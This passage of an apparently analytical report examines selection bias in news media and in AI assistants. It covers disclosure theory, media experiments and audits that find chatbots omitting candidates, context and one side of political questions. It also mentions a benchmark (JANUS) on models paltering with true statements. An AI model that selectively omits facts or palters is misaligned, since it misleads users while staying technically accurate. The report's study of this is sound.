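The key coefficient, φ, was negative and remained significant in all the researchers' robustness checks. This means that newspapers that endorse Democrats gave high unemployment less coverage under a Democratic president, compared with newspapers that endorse Republicans. When unemployment was one percentage point above average, strongly pro-Republican newspapers published about 10 percent fewer articles on it under Bush than under Clinton, while strongly pro-Democratic ones published about 7 percent more. The researchers found no such pattern for inflation.

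The model can't detect a bias that all the newspapers share. If they had all been equally lenient toward Clinton when unemployment was high, ζₜ would have absorbed the effect and φ would have been zero. Larcinese and colleagues therefore make claims only about how newspapers compare with one another. For example, when the budget deficit was one percentage point above average, newspapers with strongly Republican readers ran about 20 percent more stories on it under Bush than under Clinton, and newspapers with strongly Democratic readers ran about 28 percent more. The newspapers with Democratic readers were tougher on Bush than those with Republican readers, but the figures don't show whether 20 percent was too little, 28 percent was too much, or both groups were wrong.

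Researchers can also study a single newspaper over a longer period. Before 1965, the *Los Angeles Times* gave high unemployment and inflation more coverage under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones. After 1965 the difference disappeared. Otis Chandler had become publisher in 1960, and the paper had begun to endorse many more Democrats, while California's voters had changed much less. The timing suggests that the earlier tilt came from the people running the paper rather than its readers, though this is only one newspaper.

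### Comparing outlets with one another

Most subjects have no permit office or monthly statistic, so researchers often use other outlets' coverage as the reference list, as Galeazzi and colleagues did when they pooled events reported by Italian outlets. In *All the Rioting That's Fit to Print*, Myers and Caniglia (2004) took this approach to race-related civil disorders in the United States in 1968 and 1969. They used a list of 1,114 disorders that a research centre at Brandeis University had compiled by paying a clippings service to read every daily newspaper in the country. Fewer than half of the disorders appeared in the *New York Times* or the *Washington Post*. In April 1968, the *Times* reported the occupation of buildings at Columbia University but not a riot in Cincinnati that led to two deaths and nearly 300 arrests. Location probably had a large influence on what the *Times* reported.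 According to Ortiz and colleagues, the study found that the newspaper was thirty times more likely to report a disorder in New York City than one elsewhere.

Such gaps can mislead scholars as well as readers, because many studies of unrest have taken their data from one or two national newspapers. When Myers and Caniglia repeated earlier analyses using only events reported in the *Times* or the *Post*, some results changed substantially. They acknowledge that their own list has a similar weakness, since it can't include disorders that no newspaper reported.

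Bourgeois, Rappaz and Aberer (2018), in *Selection Bias in News Coverage*, compared outlets on a much larger scale using GDELT, a database that records which news outlets around the world mention which events. In each of five weeks in late 2016, their data included more than 9,000 outlets and between 77,000 and 89,000 events.

Their method adapts the systems that recommend products to customers, treating outlets as the customers and events as the products. The model assigns 20 numbers to each outlet and 20 to each event. To score how likely an outlet is to cover an event, it multiplies each of the outlet's numbers by the event's matching number and adds up the results. Training adjusts the numbers so that events an outlet covered score higher than those it didn't.

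The researchers then tested the model on one event per outlet that they had held back. They paired each with a random event that the outlet had not covered, and the model gave the covered event the higher score more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This shows that coverage is predictable, not that it is biased. A news site in Kerala covers more events in India than in Canada, so a model could do well on this test without learning anything about editors' politics. When the researchers grouped outlets with similar preferences, the groups mostly reflected geography, ownership and medium, with no clear division between left and right. One group consisted of local television stations that carried the ABC, CBS or Fox name but had the same operator.

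Bourgeois and colleagues point out that an outlet may fail to cover an event because it rejected the story or because it never knew about it, and their data can't distinguish the two. They also dropped every event that fewer than five outlets covered, because the model needs several examples to learn from. This makes sense for predicting coverage, but it removes the neglected events that matter most in a study of omission.

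Outlets can also cover the same subject but choose different facts about it. Chen and colleagues looked for such differences in 1.8 million articles that 519 sources published in 2020. For each pair of names, such as Iran and the United States, they collected the sentences that mention both and masked the names. A language model then converted each sentence into a set of numbers that represents its context. Averaging these numbers for each outlet gives a profile of what the outlet tends to discuss when the two names appear together. Among 100 common pairs, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets differed most on the House of Representatives and the Senate, followed by Iran and the United States, and Donald Trump and the FBI. They hardly differed on Joe Biden and Kamala Harris.

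The researchers then tried to predict outlets' political leanings from their profiles for 20 pairs of names. Their best classifier, which used a specially trained language model, correctly labelled 31 of 41 new outlets as left, centre or right, compared with 28 when it used an off-the-shelf model. The profiles evidently carry some information about politics, but part of it may be narrative bias, because a sentence's context includes its wording as well as the facts it mentions. Chen and colleagues compare only topics that all the outlets cover, and they say that a difference between two outlets does not show which one is biased.

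### Offering journalists a story

If a newspaper interviews more liberal candidates than conservative ones, the reason may be that the liberals were running in closer races or had better press officers. An experiment can rule out such explanations by varying only the candidate's politics.

Hassell, Holbein and Miles (2020) ran such an experiment for *There Is No Liberal Media Bias in Which News Stories Political Journalists Choose to Cover*. They offered US political journalists the chance to cover a candidate whose ideology they varied at random. The journalists showed no more interest when the candidate was liberal, even though most of those surveyed were left of centre.

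This is good evidence that journalists' personal politics need not determine which stories they pursue. Individual journalists could still be biased, with those favouring each side cancelling out in the average. The finding also doesn't necessarily conflict with Groeling's results. Journalists respond to candidates early in the process, and an editor may still drop the story. Whether a television network airs its own poll is a different kind of choice, and the four networks in Groeling's study may not be typical of the press.

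### Estimating how many events are missing

Ecologists have a way to estimate the number of fish in a lake without catching all of them. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This is called capture–recapture. Hendrix and Salehyan (2015) applied it to event data, treating two news agencies' reports of social conflict in Africa as the two catches. The simplest version of the formula is:

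estimated total = (events on list A × events on list B) / events on both lists

Suppose list A has 60 events, list B has 50, and 30 are on both. List B includes 30 of the 60 events on list A, so it appears to include half of all events. If its 50 events are half the total, the total is 100. The two lists contain 80 different events, which leaves 20 on neither.

The calculation assumes that an event is equally likely to appear on list B whether or not it is on list A. This is often untrue of news outlets, which tend to notice the same things, and the estimate can then be far too low. Of the 382 events in the Madison police records, the *Capital Times* mentioned 116, the *Wisconsin State Journal* mentioned 104, and both papers mentioned 99. The formula gives a total of about 122. Since the papers mentioned 121 events between them, a researcher without the police records would conclude that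 they had missed just one, when they had missed 261.

This can happen even when the two papers report independently. Suppose there are 100 large events and 100 small ones, and each paper independently reports 80 percent of the large events and 10 percent of the small ones. On average, each paper reports 90 events and 65 appear in both, so the formula gives about 125 when the true total is 200. Separate estimates for large and small events would correctly give 100 each, but the estimate for small events would depend on a single event that both papers reported. If both happened to report two of the same small events, the estimate would drop from 100 to 50.

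Outlets with opposite biases instead make the estimate too high. In the vaccine example from the beginning of this report, one outlet covers only the six setbacks and the other only the six successes. They have no stories in common, so the formula would require dividing by zero. If the first outlet also reported one success, the lists would have seven and six events with one in common, and the estimate would be 42 events when there were only 12.

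It therefore helps to use lists compiled for different reasons, such as a police log and a newspaper archive, and preferably more than two. Even a good estimate gives only the number of missing events and doesn't identify them. Separate estimates for good and bad news would provide the true mix of events, which Galeazzi and colleagues' index lacks. Each estimate would still need lists that don't share blind spots.

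### What each method can establish

| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with outside records | Which recorded events an outlet left out, and whether the omissions lean one way | What the outlet left out where there are no records, or what the ideal selection would be |
| Comparison between outlets | Which outlets make similar choices and which differ | Which outlet is biased, or what all of them ignore |
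| Experiment | Whether one feature of a story changes journalists' interest in it | How the outlet's published coverage leans overall |
| Capture–recapture | Roughly how many events are missing, if the lists are independent | Which events are missing, or how many if the lists miss the same ones |

Comparing the two vaccine outlets would show that they choose different events, but not whether one or both were biased. Adding a third outlet that reported a mixture wouldn't answer that question, because its mixture might be wrong. A health regulator's register of batch recalls, side effects and trial results would be much more useful. If the register listed six setbacks and six successes, a researcher could say exactly what each outlet had left out and that both selections were one-sided. If it listed six setbacks and only one success, the setbacks-only outlet would have missed a single event.

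## How far can accurate but selective information mislead people?

Suppose there are ten equally strong findings on whether a claim is true, five for it and five against. A reader starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1. Each finding is twice as likely to favour the claim if the claim is true as if it is false, so a favourable finding doubles the odds and an unfavourable one halves them. After reading all ten, the reader is back at 1 to 1.

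If a source reports only the five favourable findings, the odds double five times and reach 32 to 1. The reader is then about 97 percent sure of a claim on which the evidence is evenly split, and a fact-checker would find no false statement in the report. If the source also reports two of the five unfavourable findings, the odds fall only to 8 to 1.

This calculation is simpler than most real cases. Two studies of the same patients, for example, should count for little more than one, and most readers have more than one source. But the result depends most on the reader's trust, because the odds reach 32 to 1 only if the reader assumes that the source has reported everything it found.

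### Why a sceptical reader would not be misled

Grossman (1981) argued in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that a seller who cannot lie cannot mislead rational buyers by staying silent. In his example, a seller has boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and can say as much or as little as he likes, as long as it is true.

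Buyers might at first assume that an unlabelled box is about average, with 50 apples. Sellers with more than 50 would then label their boxes to get a higher price. Once buyers realise this, they expect an unlabelled box to hold fewer than 50, perhaps 25 on average, which gives sellers with 30 or 40 a reason to label theirs too. This repeats until only the empty boxes have no label. Economists call this unravelling. It applies to vague labels as well: a box marked "at least six apples" must contain exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so.

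Milgrom published a similar argument in the same year, and *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) credits both economists with the result. The result implies that a reader who knows there were ten findings, and that the source wants to promote the claim, will assume the five missing findings were unfavourable. That reader stays at 1 to 1, so the source gains nothing by hiding them.

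### What the reader has to know

This is a serious objection to the 32-to-1 example, but it depends on much more than the source being truthful. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises two conditions from the economic literature. Disclosure has to be free, and the audience has to know that the source is informed. If disclosure is costly, sources with moderately bad news may keep quiet. If the source might be uninformed, the audience can't tell whether a silent source is hiding something or doesn't know.

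News outlets and AI assistants often fail both conditions. Printing a number on a box costs almost nothing, but a newspaper has limited space and a useful answer has to be fairly short. A 200-word answer about a vaccine leaves out hundreds of facts, most of them unimportant, so it would be unreasonable for a reader to treat every omission as a bad sign. The source may also not know the missing fact. A newspaper may not have heard about a recalled batch, and an assistant's training data may predate the recall.

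The reader also needs to know how much there was to disclose. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* gives the example of a trading record whose length the audience doesn't know. Someone who leaves out the bad periods can pretend that the record is short. A source can do the same with findings. Suppose a reader knows that a source reports only favourable findings, but doesn't know whether there were five findings or ten. The table shows how likely the reader would think the claim is after seeing five favourable findings, assuming that each finding has a two-thirds chance of favouring a true claim and a one-third chance of favouring a false one.

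| Reader's initial estimate of the chance that there were ten findings | Odds after seeing five favourable findings |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 32 to 1 |
| 10 percent | 7.6 to 1 |
| 50 percent | 1.9 to 1 |
| 100 percent | 1 to 1 |

Even a slight suspicion that a source is reporting selectively removes much of the reader's error. But suspicion also makes readers trust honest sources too little. If there really were only five findings and all of them were favourable, a reader who had allowed a 10 percent chance that there were ten would believe the claim less than they should.

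Some readers don't suspect an omission because it hasn't occurred to them that there could be a bad fact to disclose. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist whose product may have an adverse effect that only some customers have thought of. The more customers are unaware of it, the less likely the firm is to disclose, because disclosure would alert people who would otherwise not have worried. Users of an AI assistant can be in a similar position, even though the assistant isn't selling anything. Someone who asks only whether a vaccine works may not know to ask about side effects, which the assistant would probably have described if asked.

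Grossman's buyers also know which way the seller wants to mislead them, since every seller wants the box to seem full. Regular viewers of a partisan channel may have a fair idea of what it would prefer not to report. Users of an AI assistant often don't know whether an answer is slanted, let alone in which direction, so they can't work out what kind of fact is likely to be missing.

### Do people treat silence as bad news?

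Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested unravelling in a laboratory where all these conditions held. They had 212 students play 45 rounds of a game with changing partners. In each round, a computer drew a number from 1 to 5 and showed it to one player, the sender, who could reveal it or say nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Both players knew this, and knew that the sender had seen the number and couldn't lie.

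Senders revealed nearly all the 4s and 5s, 89 percent of the 3s, 41 percent of the 2s and 6 percent of the 1s. The hidden numbers averaged 1.58, but receivers guessed 2.02 on average. A receiver who inferred nothing from silence would have guessed 3, the average of the five numbers, so receivers made about 70 percent of the correction needed. The economists' argument therefore describes a real tendency, but it was too weak to produce full unravelling.

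Guesses improved very little after the first few rounds, probably because the players never found out what the hidden numbers were. In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues revealed the numbers after each round, and play moved towards full unravelling. Telling receivers how often senders had disclosed each number also improved their guesses, but telling them the average disclosed number did not. News readers seldom get either kind of helpful feedback, and can read an outlet for years without learning which stories it left out.

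*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) isolated the effect of selection. Participants estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess. If there were fewer than three of these, it added numbers from the other side to reach three.

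For example, a participant who sees 130 and guesses "above" might then be shown 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130. But the two hidden numbers must be below 100, where the possible values average 70, so the best estimate of the average of all six is 110. Someone who forgets about the hidden numbers overestimates by 20.

A control group received the same information, but saw the expected value of each hidden number, 70 or 130, on the screen instead of having to infer it. The large difference between the groups therefore came from people's failure to allow for selection. Among participants who followed a consistent approach, 87 percent either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely.

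Participants had passed a test on how the computer chose what to show, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain why they neglected the hidden numbers. A reminder to think about those numbers cut the neglect by about half. More complicated arithmetic increased it, even when the hidden numbers were equally easy to infer. Enke concludes that for many people the missing information never comes to mind.

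This is the cleanest evidence that selection by itself misleads people, but the setting is artificial. Outside the laboratory, nobody tells readers a source's selection rule, so they may neglect selection even more. But they may also neglect it less, because many people already distrust partisan news and have no reason to distrust a computer that shows random numbers.

### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

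Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, ran a field experiment to test what happens when regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News change their source of real news. Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, describes the 763 participants as overwhelmingly strong conservatives who watched an average of 14 hours of Fox's evening programmes a week. The researchers randomly chose about 40 percent of them and offered them $15 an hour to watch Fox's rival CNN during September 2020. That group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week.

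Broockman and Kalla told Picot in a *Priority Theme Spotlight* interview that they had suspected partisan channels don't "tell the whole story", especially about their own side's mistakes. They call this partisan coverage filtering, which means that a channel reports or ignores information according to whether it helps the channel's side. They found that Fox was far less likely than CNN to cover Donald Trump's failures on Covid-19, while CNN was far less likely than Fox to cover his success in getting Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain to normalise relations.

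According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, members of the group that watched CNN became 6 percentage points more likely than the others to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States, 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They rated their warmth towards Trump about 3 points lower, but the researchers saw no effect on how people voted. Two months later, most participants had gone back to Fox and the changes had largely faded.

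The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of selection. The researchers, quoted in Mediaite's *What Happens To Fox News Viewers When They Are Paid*, name three ways in which partisan channels influence viewers: agenda setting (which issues they emphasise), framing (how they present them) and coverage filtering. Switching channels changed all three at once, along with viewers' exposure to questionable claims, such as Fox's suggestion that voting by mail would increase the risk of fraud. The belief about other countries' handling of the pandemic is the most likely to reflect selection, because Fox, Broockman told Lempinen, gave its viewers essentially no information about how much higher American infection rates were. But CNN also stressed the severity of the crisis and Trump's apparent failings, so its tone may have contributed.

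A 6-point shift is tiny compared with the move from 50 to 97 percent in the ten-findings example. This is partly because these viewers had strong opinions and years of other information, and could keep watching Fox during the month. The experiment measured the effect of a few weeks of different news, so it could not show how much years of one-sided coverage had already contributed to their beliefs.

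The results also bear on Grossman's sceptical reader. After watching CNN, participants agreed less (by 0.20 standard deviations) that Fox would discuss something bad that Trump had done. They apparently needed a second source to become more suspicious of what Fox left out. Their opinion of CNN didn't change, although CNN was also filtering its coverage.

### True stories about vaccines on Facebook

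Selective coverage may have a small effect on each reader and still matter a great deal if enough people see it. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimated how 13,206 links about Covid-19 vaccines affected Americans' willingness to be vaccinated, and compared links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation with unflagged links that still suggested vaccines were harmful.

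The researchers first showed people headlines from 130 stories and measured how each affected their intention to get vaccinated, according to *Study*, a CIDRAP news report on the research. They used these results to predict the effect of all the links that circulated from January to March 2021, then multiplied each predicted effect by the number of views. The flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per US Facebook user, and the unflagged vaccine-sceptical links by an estimated 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

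The difference came from how many people saw the links. Flagged links were more persuasive per view, but they received only 8.7 million views, or 0.3 percent of all views of vaccine links. A single accurate *Chicago Tribune* story, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination, received more than six times as many views as all the flagged links combined. In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen gives a rough estimate that 3 million more people might have been vaccinated had they not seen the unflagged content.

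These figures show that tests for false statements can miss most of the content that changes people's minds, but they are weaker evidence about selection. The larger category consisted of unflagged stories that the researchers predicted would reduce vaccination, and some may have contained errors that nobody had checked for. The researchers also compared seeing a headline with not seeing it. To isolate the effect of an omission, they would have needed to show some people the same headline with the missing context, such as how many vaccinated people would be expected to die from unrelated causes in any two weeks.

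A fall in vaccination intentions doesn't prove that a reader was misled, because someone who learns about a real but rare risk may reasonably become a little more hesitant. The story is misleading if it makes the risk seem larger than it is. Allen gives a clearer example from politics. The most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 election was a true report that military ballots, mostly for Trump, had been found in the trash. The headline didn't mention that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

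### Accurate summaries written by an AI model

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, ran a similar test with AI-generated text. They asked 1,912 Americans to read accurate summaries of two historical events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Participants read either Wikipedia's account or one from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers used GPT-4o's default summaries as well as ones they had prompted it to write with a liberal or conservative slant. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

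| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal prompt | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative prompt | 3.36 |

The default summaries moved opinion by 0.10 points relative to Wikipedia, or 14 percent of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.14). If opinions followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

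The finding is small and fairly fragile. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no statistically significant effect in any group, though weak effects are harder to detect in smaller groups. Karell says in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) that the effects are modest but could compound for people who often use chatbots for facts. That is plausible, but repeated use would have to keep pushing people in the same direction. Participants read only two summaries, and the changes among the Fox viewers faded once they returned to their old habits.

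This study doesn't isolate the effect of selection either, because GPT-4o's summaries could have differed from Wikipedia's in the facts they included, in their wording, or in both. The result also doesn't show which text gave the fairer account, since Wikipedia is a comparison rather than a neutral standard. The researchers measured opinions about strikes and school curricula, and people can change those opinions without holding any false belief about what happened in Seattle.

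The result may not apply to newer assistants or other events. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the main experiment covered only two events, both protests by the political left. In supplementary tests, the model tended to give liberal-leaning accounts of a wide range of similar events, including anti-union protests, but the researchers didn't test how those accounts affected readers.

### Do the facts or the rhetoric persuade?

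*Just the Facts* (November 2026) helps separate the effect of facts from the effect of persuasive style, although it doesn't test omission. People in the experiment discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI whose instructions varied. When the AI provided relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade, belief in the theory fell by 11.6 points, about as much as when it was told to persuade. When it had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

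The persuasion therefore came mostly from facts, and an assistant could change minds without being instructed to persuade. This makes it more likely that an assistant's choice of facts affects what users believe, even when its tone is neutral. But the researchers didn't vary which relevant facts the assistant left out, and the one-sided facts in these conversations presumably moved people towards the truth.

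*JANUS* (2026) evaluates how language models distort accurate material when they are given a goal. It draws on earlier research into paltering, the use of true statements to create a misleading impression. Measuring the effect on users would require a different experiment, closer to Enke's. One group would read an accurate answer that left out an important fact, and another would read the same answer with the fact restored and the tone and length kept as similar as possible. Telling a third group that the answer might be incomplete would show whether a warning was enough or whether users needed the missing fact itself.

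## Do audits of AI assistants check what the answers leave out?

Suppose there are ten important facts for each side of a disputed question, and three AI assistants answer it without making a false statement. The thorough assistant mentions nine of the facts for each side. The lopsided assistant mentions nine for one side and three for the other. The brief assistant mentions six for each side.

| Assistant | Facts for side A | Facts for side B | Accuracy | Share of all 20 facts |
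|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 100% | 90% |
| Lopsided | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 100% | 60% |
| Brief | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 100% | 60% |

An accuracy audit divides the number of true statements in an answer by the total number of statements. Missing facts don't affect either number, so all three assistants score 100 percent. An auditor needs a list of facts the answer could have included to distinguish the thorough assistant from the other two, and must also score each side separately to distinguish the lopsided assistant from the brief one. If each fact doubles or halves the odds, as in the earlier example of the ten findings, the brief answer leaves a trusting, undecided reader at 1 to 1, while the lopsided answer moves them to 64 to 1.

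Some accuracy audits would even rank the thorough assistant last, because they report the share of answers that contain at least one error. A longer answer has more chances to contain one, so an assistant could improve its score by leaving things out. If each statement had an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong, about 30 percent of the thorough assistant's answers would contain an error, compared with about 22 percent for the other two.

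### Accurate answers with missing candidates

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) provides an example of accurate but incomplete answers. In January and February 2026, researchers asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries common voter questions about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, then checked the claims against official state sources. They found no factual errors in 402 responses. In an earlier test covering six states, error rates were 8.2 percent for ChatGPT and 6.9 percent for Google.

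When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate 88.9 percent of the time. The sample is small (the study's percentages fit 16 incomplete lists out of 18). Arizona was the hardest case, with at least nine declared candidates and others still filing, and every written answer about it was incomplete.

States United could measure these omissions because the full set of candidates is public record, much like the protests in the Washington police files. But the rate of incomplete lists doesn't show whether some kinds of candidates were left out more than others. The rate would be the same whether ChatGPT usually dropped obscure candidates, Republicans or Democrats.

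### Tests of false claims and news facts

NewsGuard regularly tests whether chatbots repeat known false claims or debunk them. Its *AI False Claims Monitor* counts an answer that does neither as a non-response. NewsGuard reported that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 percent of the time in January 2026. OECD's *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025) gives NewsGuard's rate for August 2025 as 35 percent, up from 18 percent a year earlier. These figures show the trend only roughly, because NewsGuard tests whatever false claims are spreading at the time.

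The non-response group captures one kind of omission, a missing refutation. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that this group was empty in August 2025 because the chatbots answered every prompt. An answer that refutes the false claim passes, whatever else it leaves out. If the claim is that a vaccine has killed thousands of children, an assistant could correctly deny it without mentioning the rare side effect that started the rumour, and the answer would still count as a debunk.

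The August 2026 test of foreign propaganda has the same limit. NPR found that chatbots mostly pushed back against the false narratives and did better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse than chatbots but still pushed back most of the time. These results are encouraging on falsehoods, but a chatbot can reject a false story about a war and still give a one-sided account of it.

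*Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2026) describes a much larger test of news facts. Over two weeks in February 2026, researchers wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from each day's reporting by six regional BBC services and put them to six chatbots. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6 percent correctly. This format can't reveal which facts a chatbot would leave out, because the researchers choose the facts it is asked about. A chatbot that picks the right number of people injured in a riot is marked correct even if it would never mention the riot when asked for the day's news.

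The researchers also put a false detail in some questions and recorded whether the chatbot pointed it out. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80 percent of these details, and Grok 4 flagged 59 percent. As with NewsGuard's non-responses, this test can detect only one kind of omission, a missing correction.

### Which sources do the assistants use?

The Stanford researchers also analysed every link in the 12,600 answers. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2 percent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 0.0 percent. They think the main reason for the difference is probably that the BBC restricts automated access to its site and some AI companies comply. An auditor could not identify this pattern from one answer without a BBC link, but it is clear when nearly all of a chatbot's 2,100 answers lack one.

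An answer that doesn't use a particular source may still include its facts, since another outlet may have reported them. But the choice of source can change which facts the answer gives. For questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any other site, and their accuracy was 79.3 percent, compared with about 89 to 91 percent for the other five regions. The BBC's Hindi service had reported that Indians made up 7 percent of the world's merchant mariners, but a chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave the share as 10 to 12 percent, and answered 10. Across all languages, more than 70 percent of errors came from failing to find a relevant source or relying on one with different facts. If chatbots often answer from a different source than the user would expect, they probably also leave out facts that only the local report contained, but the audit didn't measure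 these omissions.

NewsGuard's election audit of September 2026 checked whether chatbots' answers left out their sources' partisan ties. Its analysts asked seven chatbots about elections, using prompts connected with six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites that look like local newspapers but have ties to political groups. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 81 of the 168 answers (48.2 percent) cited at least one such site, and that only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 7.7 percent of all answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

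The rate ranged from 29.2 percent for Grok to 70.8 percent for ChatGPT, but each chatbot gave only about 24 answers, so small differences between chatbots mean little. Because the prompts involved these particular sites, the rates probably overstate how often a voter with an ordinary question would encounter such a site. NewsGuard also sells the kind of source label it was checking for, though this doesn't make its count wrong.

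The left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of answers and the right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent, a ratio of about three to one. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbots prefer left-leaning sources. If those networks had published three times as many relevant articles, a chatbot that picked articles at random would have produced about the same ratio. As with the Italian vaccine news, a measured imbalance is hard to interpret without knowing what there was to choose from.

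### Journalists' judgements of missing context

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), checked for omissions directly. In it, 271 journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers to 30 common news questions. One criterion was context, meaning enough information and relevant perspectives for a non-expert to understand the issue. The journalists found significant problems with context in 14 percent of answers. The study's tables show lesser problems in another 31 percent, so nearly half the answers left out something a journalist thought the reader needed.

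Some of the examples show how an omission can mislead. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, or about 11 percent. According to its source, researchers could study only 29 of those events in detail, so the correct share was 25 of 29, or 86 percent. ChatGPT called all 219 events "analyzed", so a strict fact-checker might have caught the error. In another case, Copilot cited an article based on a radio debate between two opposing views but mentioned only one of them.

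In these ratings, too, accuracy was a poor guide to completeness. Leaving aside direct quotes, the journalists found significant inaccuracies in about 18 percent of Copilot's answers and 20 percent of ChatGPT's. But they found significant problems with context in 23 percent of Copilot's answers and only 10 percent of ChatGPT's. An audit of accuracy alone would have ranked Copilot slightly ahead. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought Copilot did badly on context because it gave the shortest answers. If so, Copilot is more like the brief assistant than the lopsided one.

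The journalists had no list of facts that each answer should contain, so they could mark down only the omissions they noticed. The share of answers with significant context problems ranged from 4 percent at one broadcaster to 24 percent at another, and the EBU says some of the variation in the ratings is probably due to journalists applying the criteria differently. The assistants were free versions from May and June 2025, so the rates may be out of date.

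A journalist who rates one answer at a time also can't see how the selection changes from one user to another. When Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, the answer was that he was mainly targeting Canada and Mexico. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity the same question, the main target in the answer was the European Union. The comparison isn't clean, because the assistants were different and each broadcaster had asked for its own reporting as a source. But a reader of either answer would have had little reason to suspect that the emphasis depended on who was asking.

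Journalists in the study had to explain every problem they rated as significant, and they gave 376 such ratings for context. Sorting those explanations by which side the missing information would have helped could show more about whether omissions favor one side than the published rates do.

### Counting which way the answers lean

In May 2026, Forum AI, a start-up led by Meta's former head of news partnerships, Campbell Brown, published an audit of 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *Introducing NewsBench* explains that AI judges, which the company had calibrated against a bipartisan group of experts, scored the answers for accuracy, neutrality and source quality. Almost a quarter failed on neutrality. ChatGPT's failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's five times, while Grok's leaned right four times as often as left.

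Totals like these can reveal a consistent lean, which no single answer could, but they don't show how much of it comes from omission. Most of the company's examples concern things the chatbots said. For instance, ChatGPT named Trump as the clearest case of political corruption, and Grok took the right-wing position on voter ID laws whether the prompt said the laws protect democracy or threaten it. An answer that left out one side's best evidence might also fail, but it would be counted in the same total. The judges agreed with the experts 86 percent of the time, but they may have found a loaded phrase easier to spot than a missing fact.

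The company's accuracy score may also penalise completeness. The company reports that about 30 percent of answers contained at least one factual error, with rates from 9 percent for ChatGPT to 43 percent for Grok. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* quotes its finding that the most professional-looking answers were the most likely to contain "buried factual errors". Length might explain part of this, if those answers made more claims. An error rate per claim would help to show whether they were less accurate or just more thorough.

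The *Washington Post* used a simpler test that comes closer to measuring omission. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked the models behind several chatbots more than two dozen political questions, limited each answer to 30 words, and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Google's Gemini gave both sides more than 90 percent of the time. The Decoder identifies the OpenAI model as GPT-5.5 and reports that 70 percent of answers from DeepSeek's V4 Pro were exclusively left-leaning.

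The word limit makes the test more sensitive, because an answer with room for only one or two arguments reveals which ones the model puts first. It also makes the percentages a poor estimate of what users normally see. Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more space for context, and OpenAI and Google said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. Gemini mentioned both sides within 30 words, so the limit can't fully explain those answers. Chance isn't a good explanation either, because Schaul asked every question five times and the shares of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable.

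The test's main weakness as a measure of selection is its broad categories. The lopsided assistant, with nine facts on one side and three on the other, would count as giving both sides. The test can detect a side that is missing completely, but not one that gets much less than its share.

### OpenAI's measure of asymmetric coverage

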